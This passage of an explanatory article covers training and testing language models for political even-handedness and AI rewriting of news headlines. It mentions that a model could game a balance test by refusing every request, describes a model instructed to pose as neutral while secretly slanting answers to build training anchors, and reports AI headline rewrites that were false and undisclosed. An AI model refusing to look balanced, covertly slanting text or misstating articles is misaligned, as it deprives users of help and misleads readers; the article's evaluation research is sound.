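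Their test uses 50 pairs of subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. The model gets the same requests about both subjects in a pair, for example to argue that each is good or bad. A judge model scores how evenly the two answers treat their subjects, and separately how fully each answer does what the user asked. The second score is necessary because a model could look even-handed by refusing every request.

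The training works differently. For about 500 controversial topics, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two answers to the request "Tell me about" the topic. Its instructions were to pose as a neutral assistant while secretly giving a left-wing spin in one and a right-wing spin in the other, without any false claims. These two texts are the anchors. The model in training then answers the same request, and a judge places its answer on a scale from 1 (as slanted as the left anchor) to 5 (as slanted as the right anchor), with 3 as the midpoint. The judge also scores how much substance the answer has, and the reward is

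$$\text{reward} = \text{points for balance} \times \text{points for substance}$$

| | Facts but no assessment (0) | Vague conclusion (1) | Real conclusion (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (4) | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Somewhat slanted (2) | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Strongly slanted (1) | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Training makes the model more likely to give answers that earn high rewards. Another 500 prompts were questions about how good or bad a left-wing or right-wing position is, and the model earned rewards for answering them directly, whichever side the question favoured.

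Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model. Its score for even treatment rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its score for helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%. No larger model in the main comparison did as well on either measure. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 38.0% and 76.3%. Qwen3-14B's score also rose from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's published test with paired requests, which was not part of the training.

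A system prompt was less effective. Adding Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness to Claude Opus 4.7 raised its score for even treatment from 39.3% to 50.8% but lowered its helpfulness score from 64.3% to 52.4%. The drop in helpfulness may partly reflect how Phan and colleagues define it, since readers in an earlier survey preferred answers from models with a neutrality instruction. Anthropic's instructions call for ending a one-sided argument with opposing perspectives, and the judge deducts points when an answer discusses those perspectives at length.

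The training has a similar drawback for a newsroom. An answer that lists facts without assessing them scores zero, however balanced it is, so the plain report on the homeless shelter would probably get no points. A mildly slanted answer with a real conclusion scores higher (6 points) than a balanced one with a vague conclusion (4 points). These rewards are reasonable for a chatbot that people ask for a judgment, but a newsroom would want different ones for a model that writes news reports.

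The training also depends on its anchors. If the left anchor is more extreme than the right one, the midpoint moves left, and the model learns to treat that position as balanced. Phan and colleagues checked for this before choosing Gemini to write the anchors. When GPT-5.5 wrote them, 55% of the pairs were nearly indistinguishable, and some of the right-wing anchors were refusals to play the role or leaned left. Even with good anchors, the evidence may not support the midpoint between two activists' positions.

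Some of the pairs in the test are debatable too. One matches systemic racism with rugged individualism, and a model that praises racism less than individualism isn't showing political bias. A perfect score may therefore be undesirable. Another limitation is that all the judges were language models. Four different judges rated the trained model best, but the simulated readers of MSNBC headlines also agreed with one another and were wrong about human readers.

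### Who answers for a rewritten headline

The main objection to automatic rewriting is that it involves editorial judgment, and the system making that judgment can't be held accountable for it. In the World War II headline, o3-mini removed the reference to imprisonment but kept the words "my family", so the columnist would appear to have chosen the milder wording.

Google's experiments with AI headlines, in which publishers have no say, have produced false headlines. The Decoder's *Google AI rewrites news headlines for its Discover feed* describes an Ars Technica headline that warned readers not to expect console prices for a new gaming machine. Google replaced it with "Steam Machine price revealed", which was false. According to Columbia Journalism Review, another rewrite said the US had reversed a ban on foreign drones, when the article reported the opposite. Google says the AI headlines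 are only titles for trending topics.

Google has also tested rewriting headlines in its search results. According to TechRepublic's *Google’s AI Is Rewriting Headlines*, Google called the test "small and narrow" and said the aim was to match titles to what users search for, not to make them neutral. Search Engine Journal reports that Google doesn't disclose when it has changed a headline, and quotes an editor at The Verge comparing the practice to a bookstore "ripping the covers off the books it puts on display".

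Defenders of rewriting can reply that human editors have always rewritten headlines. Writers rarely have the final say over their headlines, and an editor may tone one down, sharpen it or replace it without asking the writer. A model that suggests a milder headline to an editor changes little about this arrangement, because the columnist still knows whom to complain to and the publication can still print a correction.

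The reply is much weaker when nobody at the publication approves the rewritten headline, or when someone else's platform rewrites it, because readers will then blame the publisher for words it never chose. Scale also matters, because editors at a hundred publications have different habits and some of their biases cancel out, whereas one model rewriting headlines for all of them would apply the same bias everywhere.

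Consistency training also requires editorial judgment, because somebody has to choose the topics, the pairs and the instructions for the anchors. Phan and colleagues published their choices, so outsiders can dispute them. Readers of a rewritten headline can dispute the choices behind it only if the publisher also shows the original.
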